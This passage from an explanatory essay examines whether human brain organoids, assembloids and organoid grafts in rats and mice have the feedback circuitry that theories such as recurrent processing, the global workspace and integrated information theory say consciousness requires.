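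A loop also needs a return path from cortex to thalamus. Patton and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic plasticity in human thalamocortical assembloids*, found axons and synapses connecting fused thalamic and cortical organoids in both directions. This is the anatomy of a level 4 loop, but it doesn't show how much the return signals affect the assembloid's overall activity.

So the second premise is out of date if "circuit" means Lavazza and Massimini's example and "organoid" includes assembloids. It remains true of a guided cortical organoid on its own. Even the most elaborate assembloids leave out most of the brain. Pașca told Carroll (2026), in *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*, that the human brain has close to 2,000 cell types, and that a few organoids joined in a row contain only some of them.

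### Rings of organoids

*Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes how Yoshiho Ikeuchi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo makes longer-range connections between organoids. Each organoid sits in its own small chamber, and narrow channels link the chambers. Axons grow towards each other along the channels and form a bundle, rather like those that connect distant parts of a brain. The researchers can change the layout of the channels to connect two, three or four organoids, including in a ring.

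*Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids* describes pairs of organoids connected by a bundle of axons. Bursts could begin in one organoid and appear in the other after a slight delay. When the researchers inhibited activity in the bundle, bursts became much rarer and isolated, uncoordinated spikes became more common. This is good evidence that the bundle shaped the activity of the whole network. The connected pairs were also more active than organoids fused directly together, and their activity was more complex. Fused organoids can also exchange signals, so keeping the two partly separate seems to matter.

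In *Multi-organoid loop cerebral connectoids exhibit enhanced neuronal network dynamics and sequence-specific entrainment*, Duenki and Ikeuchi compared rings of three and four organoids with connected pairs and single organoids. The rings had richer activity, and repeated stimulation could entrain that activity differently depending on the order of the stimuli.

These networks have long-range feedback, but it runs between organoids of one general type, whereas level 4 requires loops between different regions. Whether this difference matters for consciousness depends on whether particular regions, such as the thalamus, contribute something besides feedback.

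### What three connected organoids learned

In 2026, Chow and colleagues in Ikeuchi's laboratory published an experiment in *Communications Biology* in which connected organoids seemed to learn to tell two signals apart. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* that the researchers placed one, two or three organoids on chips covered in electrodes and left them for more than two weeks to grow connections. They then stimulated each network at two locations, 100 times a day at each, for two weeks and recorded the responses elsewhere on the chip.

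Software classified each response by which location had received the pulse. The researchers had deliberately picked locations whose responses were hard to tell apart, so at first the software was right only about half the time, no better than chance.

| Organoids on the chip | Where the two signals entered | Where the researchers recorded | Distinguishable after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two places in the same organoid | Elsewhere in that organoid | No |
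| Two | Two places in one organoid | The other organoid | No |
| Three | One place in each of two organoids | The third organoid | Yes |

In the trained networks of three, responses also became faster, more stable and more spatially distinct. Untrained networks of three did not improve in the same way. This control matters because the researchers had selected locations with unusually similar responses, and unusual measurements tend to be less extreme when repeated, so some improvement could have appeared without training.

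Chow and colleagues conclude that repeated input to a modular network can turn organoids grown in identical conditions into modules with different functions. However, the comparison between networks of two and three organoids does not isolate the effect of the extra organoid, because the signals' starting points also differed. Both signals started in the same organoid in the pairs, but in separate organoids in the networks of three, which may have made them easier to keep apart. Testing a network of three with both signals entering the same organoid would help to separate these explanations.

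*Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* also makes it doubtful that learning of this sort needs three modules. The experiment used flat cultures of cortical cells from mouse embryos, with none of the modular structure of Chow's networks. Training with two patterns of stimulation still made the cultures' responses easier for a statistical model to classify. The task was different, so Chow's organoids may still have needed three modules to improve at Chow's task, even if neural tissue in general doesn't need them to learn.

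"Learned" here means that repeated stimulation changed the tissue's responses in a way that made them easier for software to sort. The organoids had no goal, received no reward for a correct response and had no use for the distinction. Repeated use can change something without any learning, as when people wear a footpath across a lawn. Unlike a lawn, nervous systems probably do store what they learn as changes in their connections. But in an animal, those changes affect what it does next, and the changes on the chip had no such effect.

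### Pong and other claims about learning

An experiment by Kagan and colleagues (2022) came closer to ordinary learning, because the neurons' activity had consequences for what happened to them. They grew human or mouse neurons in a flat layer on an array of electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong:

1. Electrodes stimulated one area of the culture in a pattern that encoded the position of the ball.
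2. Software compared the activity of other areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular stimulus. If it missed, the culture received several seconds of irregular stimulation and the game restarted.

The cultures' rallies became longer within a 20-minute session, though they remained short by human standards. Cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses didn't improve like this. Kagan and colleagues saw the result as support for the idea that neurons act to make their input more predictable.

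A simpler mechanism might produce much the same result. Irregular stimulation after a miss would tend to disrupt the pattern of activity that led to it, while regular stimulation after a hit might leave the successful pattern in place. The culture could then gradually play better without representing a ball or preferring one outcome to another. This would still be a kind of adaptation, and arguably of learning, but it would need very little structure.

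The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues used the word to mean responsiveness to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. A culture could be responsive in this way without experiencing anything, so the title doesn't establish that the neurons were conscious.

*Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment* (2012) describes an earlier loop through an environment, in which cultured neurons controlled a wheeled robot. Two electrodes delivered information from the robot's sensors, and groups of eight to ten electrodes read out activity for each wheel. The cultures had no natural input or output areas, so the researchers first stimulated various sites and counted the spikes elsewhere to find pairs that would work. A loop of level 5 is therefore fairly easy to build with electronics, even for tissue that has only an active local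 network.

Zimmer describes Brainoware, a system from Feng Guo's laboratory at Indiana University that turned recordings of eight people saying two vowels into electrical signals and sent them to an organoid. Guo trained a computer to guess the vowel from the organoid's responses, and after two days of training the system did fairly well. At least some of the learning took place in the computer rather than in the neurons. The organoid's activity had no effect on which vowel came next, so Brainoware had no loop through an environment.

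Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025), in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, looked for the mechanisms of learning rather than learned behaviour. They stimulated organoids with rapid bursts of pulses, a standard way to change the strength of synapses, and found both short-term and longer-term changes that were specific to the input. They call these the building blocks of basic learning and memory. That description is reasonable because a brain needs synapses that change with use in order to learn, though such changes can also happen without any learning.

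Kosik's objection to many claims about learning in organoids is essentially that altered connectivity is not yet learning. This is a strong reason not to treat plasticity alone as learning, and it also applies to Chow's experiment. The objection is weaker against the Pong experiment, where performance on a task improved. Pașca is harsher about the larger claims some companies make for organoid computers, and told Zimmer that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous".

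Even undisputed learning would be weak evidence of consciousness, because learning includes changes as simple as a reflex weakening when it is triggered repeatedly. Learning does show that a network can change with its history, which may matter to some theories of consciousness.

### Human neurons in the brains of rats

A transplanted organoid gets a blood supply and can connect to the host's senses. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) placed human cortical organoids in the somatosensory cortex of newborn rats, which processes touch. Quanta Magazine's *Lab-Grown Human Cells Form Working Circuits in Rat Brains* (2022) explains that the researchers operated before the pups' brain circuits had fully formed, so the human neurons could still join them.

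The grafts grew to occupy about a third of one hemisphere. Their neurons matured further than neurons in organoids grown in a dish, and they received connections from the rat's thalamus and from other parts of its cortex. When the researchers moved the rat's whiskers, some of the human neurons responded.

To test the other direction, Revah and colleagues gave the human neurons a light-sensitive channel and trained the rats with blue and red light. Blue light made the human neurons fire and meant that licking would produce water. Red light did neither. The rats came to lick more when the blue light was on, so activity that began in the human neurons could influence their behavior.

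This is much better evidence of integration than anything from a dish. Signals from the rat's body reached the graft, and signals from the graft reached circuits that control behaviour, which are the two halves of a level 5 loop. It is less clear how much the loop matters in the rat's ordinary life, because a flash of light makes many neurons fire together, which they may never do on their own. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, also list random connections with the host among the problems of organoid grafts. A graft can be well connected to an animal's brain without having the connections the animal's own tissue would have had.

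### Mice with a mostly human cortex

In the rats, human neurons had to compete with faster-growing rat neurons for space and connections. Kaganovsky and colleagues, also from Pașca's laboratory, removed most of this competition in a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026. They engineered mice in which most of the cortex and the hippocampus (a region important for memory) never developed, then put human cortical organoids into the empty space.

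EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports on an experiment in which each mouse received four organoids, at a median age of 10 days. Scans two months later showed grafts in 86.2% of 29 mice. After three months, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical volume in seven mice. Cottier, in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, reports that the four organoids began with about 100,000 neurons each and that the grafts reached roughly four million neurons within a few months.

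The grafts sent axons as far as the spinal cord and showed organised activity. They also contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, which are large, elongated and very difficult to produce in a dish. But *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* (Starr, 2026) describes the tissue after about six months as comparable to human cortex in mid-gestation, without organised layers. The grafts had gained long-range connections but still lacked much of the patterned local circuit at level 3.

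Reports differ on how well the grafts worked as part of the mouse. Pașca told Starr that the human neurons form functional connections with the rest of the mouse's nervous system. According to EconoTimes, however, the paper leaves open whether electrical activity from the graft reached the mouse's own circuits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher at the Technical University of Munich, considers the cellular and anatomical integration well documented, but not the functional integration. Human fibres reached deeper brain structures and mouse neurons connected to the graft, but such connections are only a precondition for the graft and the mouse brain to work together.

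Kaganovsky and colleagues tested working memory in a Y-shaped maze. Normal mice and mice with grafts did better than chance, while mice with neither a cortex nor a graft did not. The human neurons may have restored some memory, but the graft also changed the physical and chemical surroundings of the remaining mouse tissue, and might have helped that tissue in other ways. The researchers say their results don't establish whether neurons from the graft were necessary or sufficient for any behaviour.

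The researchers also exposed some mice to five hours of very low oxygen. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) reports a pronounced injury response in the human tissue that didn't appear in nearby mouse cortex. Mice with grafts then had trouble walking normally, unlike mice without grafts. This suggests that the graft's condition affects the mouse's movement, but a damaged graft can impair the brain around it even if the graft had no role in movement before. A cleaner test would be to silence the human neurons temporarily and see what the mouse can no longer do.

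### Whose experience would it be?

Transplantation raises two easily confused questions about consciousness: whether the graft has experiences of its own, and whether it changes the animal's experience. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* separates them by dividing the time after surgery into stages. Until the graft joins the host's circuits, the two tissues work independently inside the same skull, so the question about the graft is much the same as it was in the dish, except that a blood supply may help the graft mature. Once the graft has fully joined those circuits, it is unclear whether the graft could be a separate subject with its own experiences.

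The rat, however, was very probably conscious before the operation. If the grafted human neurons receive signals from its whiskers and influence its behaviour, they may contribute to its experience even if they would have none on their own. Similarly, a piece of visual cortex helps a person see, though it would probably have no visual experience in a dish. So even if missing circuits rule out consciousness in organoids in a dish, they don't rule out a graft contributing to the rat's experience, because the graft is part of a working brain.

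When the blue light came on, the rats in the reward experiment may have felt something like a touch, because the graft was in a part of the brain that processes touch. Alternatively, the signal may have guided their licking without producing any experience. The licking shows that the signal had an effect, but not whether the rats felt it.

A graft could also make an animal's mental life poorer. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* notes that the mice given the first human brain organoid transplants, in 2018, did worse on spatial memory tasks after surgery. No one observed distress or enhanced abilities in the 2022 rat experiment.

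Pașca told Starr that the 2026 animals "are still mice", with mouse senses and mouse structures beneath the cortex. This is a good reason to think that any subject there is a mouse, rather than a human in a mouse's body, but it doesn't show that the mouse's experience is unchanged. Researchers can test movement, memory and signs of distress, but a change in experience that affected none of these would be very hard to detect. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that ethicists are asking whether such mice should be treated differently.

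## Which theories say that consciousness needs feedback between neurons?

Whether the rats felt a touch when the blue light came on depends on what it takes for neural activity to produce experience. Many leading theories give feedback a central role, but they disagree about which neurons must send signals back to which others. Ordinary organoids may already have what consciousness requires if any feedback loop is enough, but only assembloids and grafts come close if the loops must join distant parts of a brain.

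### The forward sweep and the return signals

Recurrent processing theory relies on feedback more directly than any competing theory. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed it from studies of vision. When a new image reaches the eye, signals pass through one level of the visual cortex after another. Each level takes only about 10 milliseconds, so information about the image reaches the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds (Lamme, *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, 2006). During this "feedforward sweep", neurons already respond selectively to colours, movements and even faces. Lamme argues that the sweep produces no experience by itself, and that people see the image only when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the two begin to influence each other.

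```
Forward sweep:    eye ---> V1 ---> higher visual areas ---> frontal and motor areas

Return signals:            V1 <--- higher visual areas
```

V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes.

Some of the evidence comes from backward masking, in which experimenters flash an image and then quickly show a second one, the mask, so that people don't see the first. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives 40 milliseconds as an example of the delay. The hidden image still sets off a forward sweep, which can briefly activate neurons as far away as the motor cortex. At 10 milliseconds per level, activity from the mask follows about four levels behind. By the time higher areas send back signals about the hidden image, the lower areas are already responding to the mask. Masking therefore seems to interrupt the feedback but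 not the sweep.

Experimenters can also briefly disrupt part of the cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull. A pulse over V1, at the back of the head, can stop people from seeing an image if it comes about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. Pulses over higher visual areas work at earlier times. This order suggests that the pulses block signals on their way back to V1, because the forward sweep reaches V1 before the higher areas.

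Recordings from monkeys show what the feedback might do. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) describes how V1 neurons respond to a square made of short lines on a background of lines with a different slant. At first the neurons respond equally to lines in the square and in the background, but a little later they respond more strongly to the square. Under anaesthesia, or when the monkey doesn't see the square, the early response remains but the later difference disappears.

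All of this fits the theory, but feedback itself may not be what matters. Lamme acknowledged in 2006 that recurrent processing always goes along with longer activity in higher areas, and that the longer face-selective neurons stay active, the more visible a masked face is. Perhaps people need the prolonged activity to see, and feedback is just how the brain usually prolongs it.

In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) tested the theory's timing more directly. Fifty people each completed 1,920 trials, and a faint arrow appeared in half of them. On every trial with active stimulation, the researchers gave a magnetic pulse at 110 milliseconds, and on most of these trials they added a second pulse, either early (at 30 or 70 milliseconds) to disrupt the forward sweep or late (at 150 or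 190 milliseconds) to disrupt recurrent processing. Participants said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way they thought the arrow pointed.

Early pulses reduced conscious detection more than late pulses did, whereas late pulses should have reduced it more if only recurrent processing were conscious. Allen and colleagues measured detection as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and had set the brightness of the arrow so that this came to about 0.5 without stimulation. Early pulses lowered it by 0.06 more than late pulses. In exploratory analyses, late pulses had more effect on how readily people said yes, which led the researchers to suggest that recurrent processing may have more to do with the decision to report.

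This is good evidence against a clean split between an unconscious sweep and conscious feedback, but weaker evidence against the claim that feedback is necessary, because conscious vision could well need both phases. An early pulse also deprives every later stage of its input, and the pulse at 110 milliseconds had already disturbed the return signals in all the conditions that Allen and colleagues compared.

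A more radical dissent comes from *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, which argues that activity arriving in V1 by the forward route already reflects visual experience, and that feedback from higher areas reflects thinking about what one sees. Few theorists accept this, but if it is right, even human visual experience doesn't need the feedback that Lamme emphasises.

### Would any loop do?

*A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives a very general version of Lamme's hypothesis: a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. This criterion is so broad that, taken literally, it would make many organoids conscious, since their bursts probably involve recurrent excitation. Parts of the spinal cord would presumably be conscious too, because motor neurons there excite cells that inhibit them in return.

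Lamme's own account is more demanding. In 2020 he tied conscious vision to perceptual organisation, which means grouping features that belong together and separating objects from their background. A V1 neuron that responds to one short line needs signals from neurons that respond to other parts of the scene before its activity can reflect whether the line belongs to a square. Similarly, a face-selective neuron can respond to a face, but seeing the face involves combining that response with information about the face's colour, shape, depth and movement. Feedback makes such combinations possible.

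A loop between arbitrary neurons wouldn't satisfy this account because it may have nothing to combine. Activity circulates during an organoid's burst, but nobody has shown that it brings together information about different features of anything. A dreaming brain organises features without current input from the eyes, but its cortex already has neurons that stand for edges, colours and faces. An organoid in a dish probably has none, although its neurons may have the gene signature of visual cortex.

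The required level of structure may still be fairly low. Lamme counts feedback within a single cortical area as well as between areas, so a patterned local circuit (level 3) with sensory input might be enough. The human grafts whose neurons responded to a rat's whiskers come much closer to this than any organoid in a dish. To find out how close, researchers would have to look for a delayed signal in the graft that depends on the wider pattern of touch, like the delayed response to the square in V1.

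Lamme also argues that this kind of processing may be enough for experience even if the subject can't report it. In one experiment he describes, people concentrated on a stream of letters while squares occasionally appeared around it. Half later said they hadn't seen any squares, yet recordings showed recurrent activity in their visual areas. These people may not have experienced the squares, or may have seen them and immediately forgotten. If they did see them, an organoid's inability to report, remember or pay attention is no evidence that it lacks experience.

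### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a very different condition in the 1980s. On his global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many of the brain's specialised systems at once. Its neural version works like this:

1. Specialised systems process sights, sounds, memories and so on in parallel, without consciousness.
2. Their results compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity.
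3. If one result exceeds a threshold, neurons in the workspace amplify it through feedback. Proponents call this sudden rise in activity ignition.
4. Long-range connections broadcast the result to the other systems, which can use it for speech, memory or action.

In people, the workspace depends mainly on long-range neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. A very simple model shows why ignition needs a loop. Let $r_t$ be the activity of a group of neurons at one moment, $I$ the input from outside and $w$ the strength with which the group excites itself:

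$$r_{t+1} = I + w\,r_t$$

In a one-way chain $w$ is 0, so the activity follows the input. If $w$ is 0.9, the activity builds up to ten times the input. If $w$ is greater than 1, the activity keeps rising until the neurons can't fire any faster. Real neurons hardly respond to very weak input, so $w$ is in effect small when activity is low and larger when activity is higher. As a result, a weak signal fades, while a slightly stronger one can ignite.

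The workspace theory requires one particular content to win a competition with others and then be broadcast. Nothing in the recordings suggests that this happens during an organoid's network-wide bursts. The bursts look a little like ignition, since they start suddenly and involve most of the neurons, but a generalised epileptic seizure also spreads through much of the brain, and it normally abolishes consciousness.

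Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, say that one would have to find a workspace, specialised systems, and two-way connections between them in an organoid. This arrangement is level 4 of the scale. Researchers can't look for the human version, because the long-range connections in a human brain are centimetres long, much longer than a whole organoid. "Global" presumably means reaching the whole system, however small. Owen and colleagues note that, on some readings, a system of several units could have a workspace, and they ask how many specialised systems the theory requires.

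It would also be hard to recognise a specialised system in an organoid. Researchers know that Broca's area is involved in speech because it is active when people speak, but an organoid doesn't speak, see or hear. Chow's network of three organoids had something like the input half of a workspace, since signals from two organoids produced distinguishable responses in the third. There was no sign that the signals competed, or that the third organoid sent the winning signal back to the other two.

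The theory that an animal is conscious of whatever its brain broadcasts globally leads Owen and colleagues to ask whether the broadcast must also reach a human graft. It would have to if the graft were part of the animal's brain, but the theory doesn't specify when a graft becomes part of it. It would be strange if a rat lost consciousness because a new piece of tissue failed to receive the broadcast, so "global" should not mean literally everywhere.

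### Two streams in one neuron

In *Cellular Mechanisms of Conscious Processing* (2020), Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum propose dendritic integration theory, which connects feedback to a specific type of cell, the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex. Each of these neurons has one set of input branches near its cell body and another at the end of a long trunk that extends towards the surface of the cortex. Forward signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other cortical areas arrives mostly at the top.

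```
feedback from other areas ---> upper branches
                                    |
                                    |   <--- thalamus helps to open this link
                                    |
forward sensory signals   ---> cell body ---> output
```

When both streams arrive together, the upper branches can produce a long-lasting calcium signal, and the cell fires a rapid burst of spikes instead of one or two. This happens only if the trunk lets the two ends of the cell influence each other, which input from the thalamus helps to control. Aru, Suzuki and Larkum propose that conscious processing depends on this coupling between the two ends. In their theory, the thalamus can therefore affect whether a person is conscious as well as what they are conscious of.

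Suzuki and Larkum tested the coupling in mice in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2020). They used light to activate the upper branches of layer 5 neurons. In awake mice this made the cell bodies fire strongly, but under three anaesthetics it did not. Shutting down part of the thalamus had much the same effect as anaesthesia. The result suggests how anaesthetics could block feedback while leaving the forward sweep mostly intact. However, anaesthetics change many things in the brain at once, so the experiment doesn't show that decoupling causes the loss of consciousness.

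The theory requires part of level 3 (mature neurons that receive the right inputs in the right layers) and part of level 4 (the thalamus and feedback from other areas). A cortical organoid therefore can't meet the condition. A thalamocortical assembloid might, but its two-way connections don't show that the two streams meet in the same mature cells. Unlike most theories in this field, this one suggests an experiment that would be feasible in an organoid. Researchers could activate the upper branches of a deep-layer neuron and test whether its cell body fires more when the thalamic part is active.

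### Monitoring, prediction and the self

Higher-order theories don't obviously require feedback. They hold that a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents that perception, for example as something the person is currently seeing. In people this probably involves the prefrontal cortex. A monitoring area could receive signals from a visual area and represent what is happening there without sending anything back. The theories do require a second system that represents the state of the first, which is more than a connection between two regions. No one has shown that an organoid or assembloid has such a system. Lamme objects that higher-order theories don't explain why an experience is unified, because the visual system combines the features before any monitoring takes place.

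In predictive processing, higher areas use feedback to send predictions of the input down to lower areas, which send up the errors. If the brightness of a patch is 10 and the prediction is 4, the error is 6, and the higher area changes its estimate to reduce the error. After several rounds, the prediction settles close to the input. Some perception may still be possible without this loop. *Hybrid predictive coding* describes a model in which a forward sweep produces a rapid best guess and recurrent processing then refines it.

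Predictive processing is mainly an account of how brains perceive, and it needs an extra claim to be a theory of which systems are conscious. If reducing prediction errors were enough for consciousness, the flat cultures that played Pong might be conscious, since Kagan and colleagues interpreted their behaviour as roughly this kind of error reduction. An organoid with no input has little to predict except its own activity.

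The temporal circuit hypothesis is the most demanding of these proposals. Owen and colleagues explain that it ties consciousness to a shifting balance between two large networks in the cortex. The default mode network is more active when people focus inward, and the dorsal attention network is more active when they attend to their surroundings. The anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, helps switch between them. In people under anaesthesia or unconscious after brain injury, brain activity reaches both networks less often.

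An organoid would need something that played each of these roles, along with a self and an environment to represent. The anterior insula contains many von Economo neurons, and the human grafts in mice contained cells that resembled them, but tissue can contain a type of cell without having the network it belongs to. A critic could also object to the hypothesis that a simple experience, such as a brief pain, doesn't need a self of this kind.

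| Theory | What it requires | Level | Organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, taken literally | Any feedback from later to earlier stages | 2 | Probably met by some single organoids |
| Recurrent processing, as Lamme develops it | Feedback that groups features into a percept | 3 or 4, normally with sensory input | Not shown; grafts come closest |
| Global workspace | Competition, ignition and broadcast among specialised systems | 4 | Not shown |
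| Dendritic integration | Two streams meeting in layer 5 neurons, with help from the thalamus | 3 and 4 | Some of the parts exist in assembloids |
| Higher-order | A system that represents the state of another | Usually 4 | Not shown |
| Predictive processing | Exchange of predictions and errors, plus a further condition for consciousness | 3 or 4, with input | Depends on the further condition |
| Temporal circuit | Switching between networks for self and environment | 4 and probably 5 | Not met |

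On nearly every reading of these theories, then, an organoid in a dish does not meet the requirements for consciousness. Kosik similarly concludes that organoids fit none of the operational definitions of consciousness. How much weight this deserves depends on how well experiments have supported the theories.

### What happened when two theories faced the same test

Most experiments on consciousness come from laboratories that already favour a theory. The Cogitate consortium tried to avoid this with an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agreed in advance which results would count against their own theory. It tested global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, measured by Φ. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

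*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen, and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets.

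The theories implied different answers to three questions:

| Question | Global workspace | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read out what a person is seeing? | **Predicted:** in the prefrontal cortex. **Found:** the category of an image, but not its identity, and little or nothing about its orientation. | **Predicted:** best in the back of the cortex. **Found:** yes, and adding prefrontal data didn't help. |
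| How does activity change while the image stays on? | **Predicted:** a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it disappears. **Found:** only the first. | **Predicted:** activity in the back of the cortex that lasts as long as the image. **Found:** yes at some sites, but information about orientation didn't last. |
| Which areas synchronise? | **Predicted:** visual areas briefly with the prefrontal cortex. **Found:** not on the planned measure, though an exploratory one supported it. | **Predicted:** lower and higher visual areas, for as long as the image lasts. **Found:** only brief synchrony. |

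The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. The person's experience changes when the image disappears, so the workspace should update. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same method found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect it. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony, but this test was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the lowest visual areas.

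Ferrante and colleagues point out that the data also count against some higher-order theorists, who likewise expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the content of visual experience. The data don't count against higher-order theorists who think that the prefrontal cortex only makes content elsewhere in the brain conscious. Recurrent processing theory did better, since it also locates visual experience towards the back of the brain, but many theories share this prediction.

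The experiment tested claims about where and when certain activity occurs in a human brain, and supporters can revise those claims while keeping the core of their theory. It did not test whether consciousness needs feedback, because participants consciously saw all of the images, leaving no unconscious condition in which feedback might have been absent. Given the results, one shouldn't be confident that organoid tissue is unconscious merely because it lacks a prefrontal cortex.

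*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the field's measurements are as much of a problem as its theories. Scalp and scanner recordings pool activity from huge numbers of neurons, and even the electrodes inside the skull didn't isolate single cells. Animal experiments can help. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

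### Consciousness or just processing?

A more general criticism could undermine much of the evidence for feedback. In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (*Neuron*, May 2026), Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hwang, Lau and LeDoux argue that standard experiments confuse consciousness with the processing of information. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* explains that a mask that makes an image invisible usually also prevents the brain from processing it properly. Differences in brain activity between seen and unseen images may therefore reflect how much information the brain processed rather than conscious experience. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, applies the criticism to most of the recent claims about consciousness in organoids, fetuses, animals and AI.

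The criticism applies to Lamme's evidence. When a mask interrupts the return signals, people no longer experience the image, but their brains also can no longer group its features. Feedback might be necessary only for the grouping. Lamme could answer that conscious seeing consists of grouping features, but the experiment was supposed to support that claim.

Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recommend studying conditions in which experience disappears while much of the processing remains. In blindsight, people with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess the location or movement of objects there well above chance. *The nature of blindsight* sets out Lamme's explanation that some signals bypass V1 and produce a forward sweep, but feedback cannot return to the damaged V1. Blindsight supports the theory, but losing V1 removes much ordinary processing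 along with the feedback. In macaques without V1, only 20 to 30% of the cells in the visual areas beyond it still respond.

Even blindsight may not separate experience from processing. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* describes critics who think that patients with blindsight have weak, degraded experiences and are too cautious to report them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), disputes Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau's related claim that the strength of the brain's signals is a confound that experimenters should remove. If strong signals are part of what makes a perception conscious, an experiment that keeps signal strength equal removes some of what it is meant to study. Deciding what counts as a confound therefore requires some idea of what consciousness is.

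The evidence that feedback accompanies conscious vision is fairly strong, but the evidence that it is the feature responsible for consciousness is much weaker.

### From human brains to everything else

Even if further experiments removed these doubts and showed that people never have visual experiences without feedback, that wouldn't prove that all consciousness requires it. Similarly, all flying birds have feathers, and birds stop flying if they lose enough of them, but flight doesn't require feathers, since bats fly without them.

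Almost all of the evidence for these theories comes from humans and a few other mammals, whose brains are organised in much the same way. *Human brain slice cultures* shows how easily a finding about such brains can be treated as a general requirement for consciousness. It concludes that slices of human brain kept alive in a dish are very unlikely to be conscious, partly because they lack the long-range connections and loops between thalamus and cortex that researchers think are necessary. That judgement is sensible, but it is only as strong as the argument that these features are necessary. Some theorists, for example, think that the midbrain can support basic experience, so they would deny that cortical loops are necessary even in people.

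Owen and colleagues likewise argue that even a theory that correctly identifies the neural basis of consciousness in people might not apply directly to an organoid. One sign researchers use to detect a global broadcast in people is the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after certain stimuli. A similar wave in an organoid might mean something else, and an organoid with a broadcast might produce a different wave because its connections are much shorter.

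Even if human consciousness depends on feedback between neurons, concluding that all consciousness does requires a reason why nothing else could do what feedback does. Lamme's account offers part of one. If experience is always unified, and separate signals can be unified only by influencing each other, then some kind of feedback seems unavoidable. Both premises are questionable, because a very simple experience might have no parts to unify, and a single neuron at the end of a one-way chain can combine many inputs.

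This will be difficult to settle by experiment. Mazor (2026), in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, observes that claims about experience in other beings are often untestable, and warns that people may then adopt whichever theory supports what they already do. Organoid researchers stand to benefit from theories on which organoids feel nothing. Those theories may still be true, but this is a reason to check how much of their support is independent of that conclusion.

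The argument about organoids, however, only needs a requirement that holds for small pieces of human neural tissue, not for every possible being. Organoids have the same kinds of neurons, transmitters and synapses as the brains on which the theories are based, so extending the theories from people to organoids is a smaller step than extending them to octopuses. But the tissue in organoids is arranged in a way that no human brain has ever been, and the theories differ on which features of the arrangement matter.

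## What does integrated information theory require of a circuit?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is unusually exact about which features of a circuit matter for consciousness. It requires loops, but it doesn't require many neurons, a particular brain region or even synapses. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published the first version in 2004, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current one.

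Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from properties that every possible experience is supposed to have, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain. Its supporters call these properties axioms, and from each one they infer a postulate, a requirement that the physical basis of an experience has to meet.

| Axiom: every experience ... | Postulate: its physical basis must ... |
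|---|---|
| exists | have causes and effects |
| exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality) | have causes and effects within itself |
| is this particular experience (information) | favour one particular past state and one particular future state |
| is a single whole (integration) | do so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately |
| has definite borders (exclusion) | consist of a definite set of units |
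| has a structure (composition) | contain parts whose causes and effects overlap |

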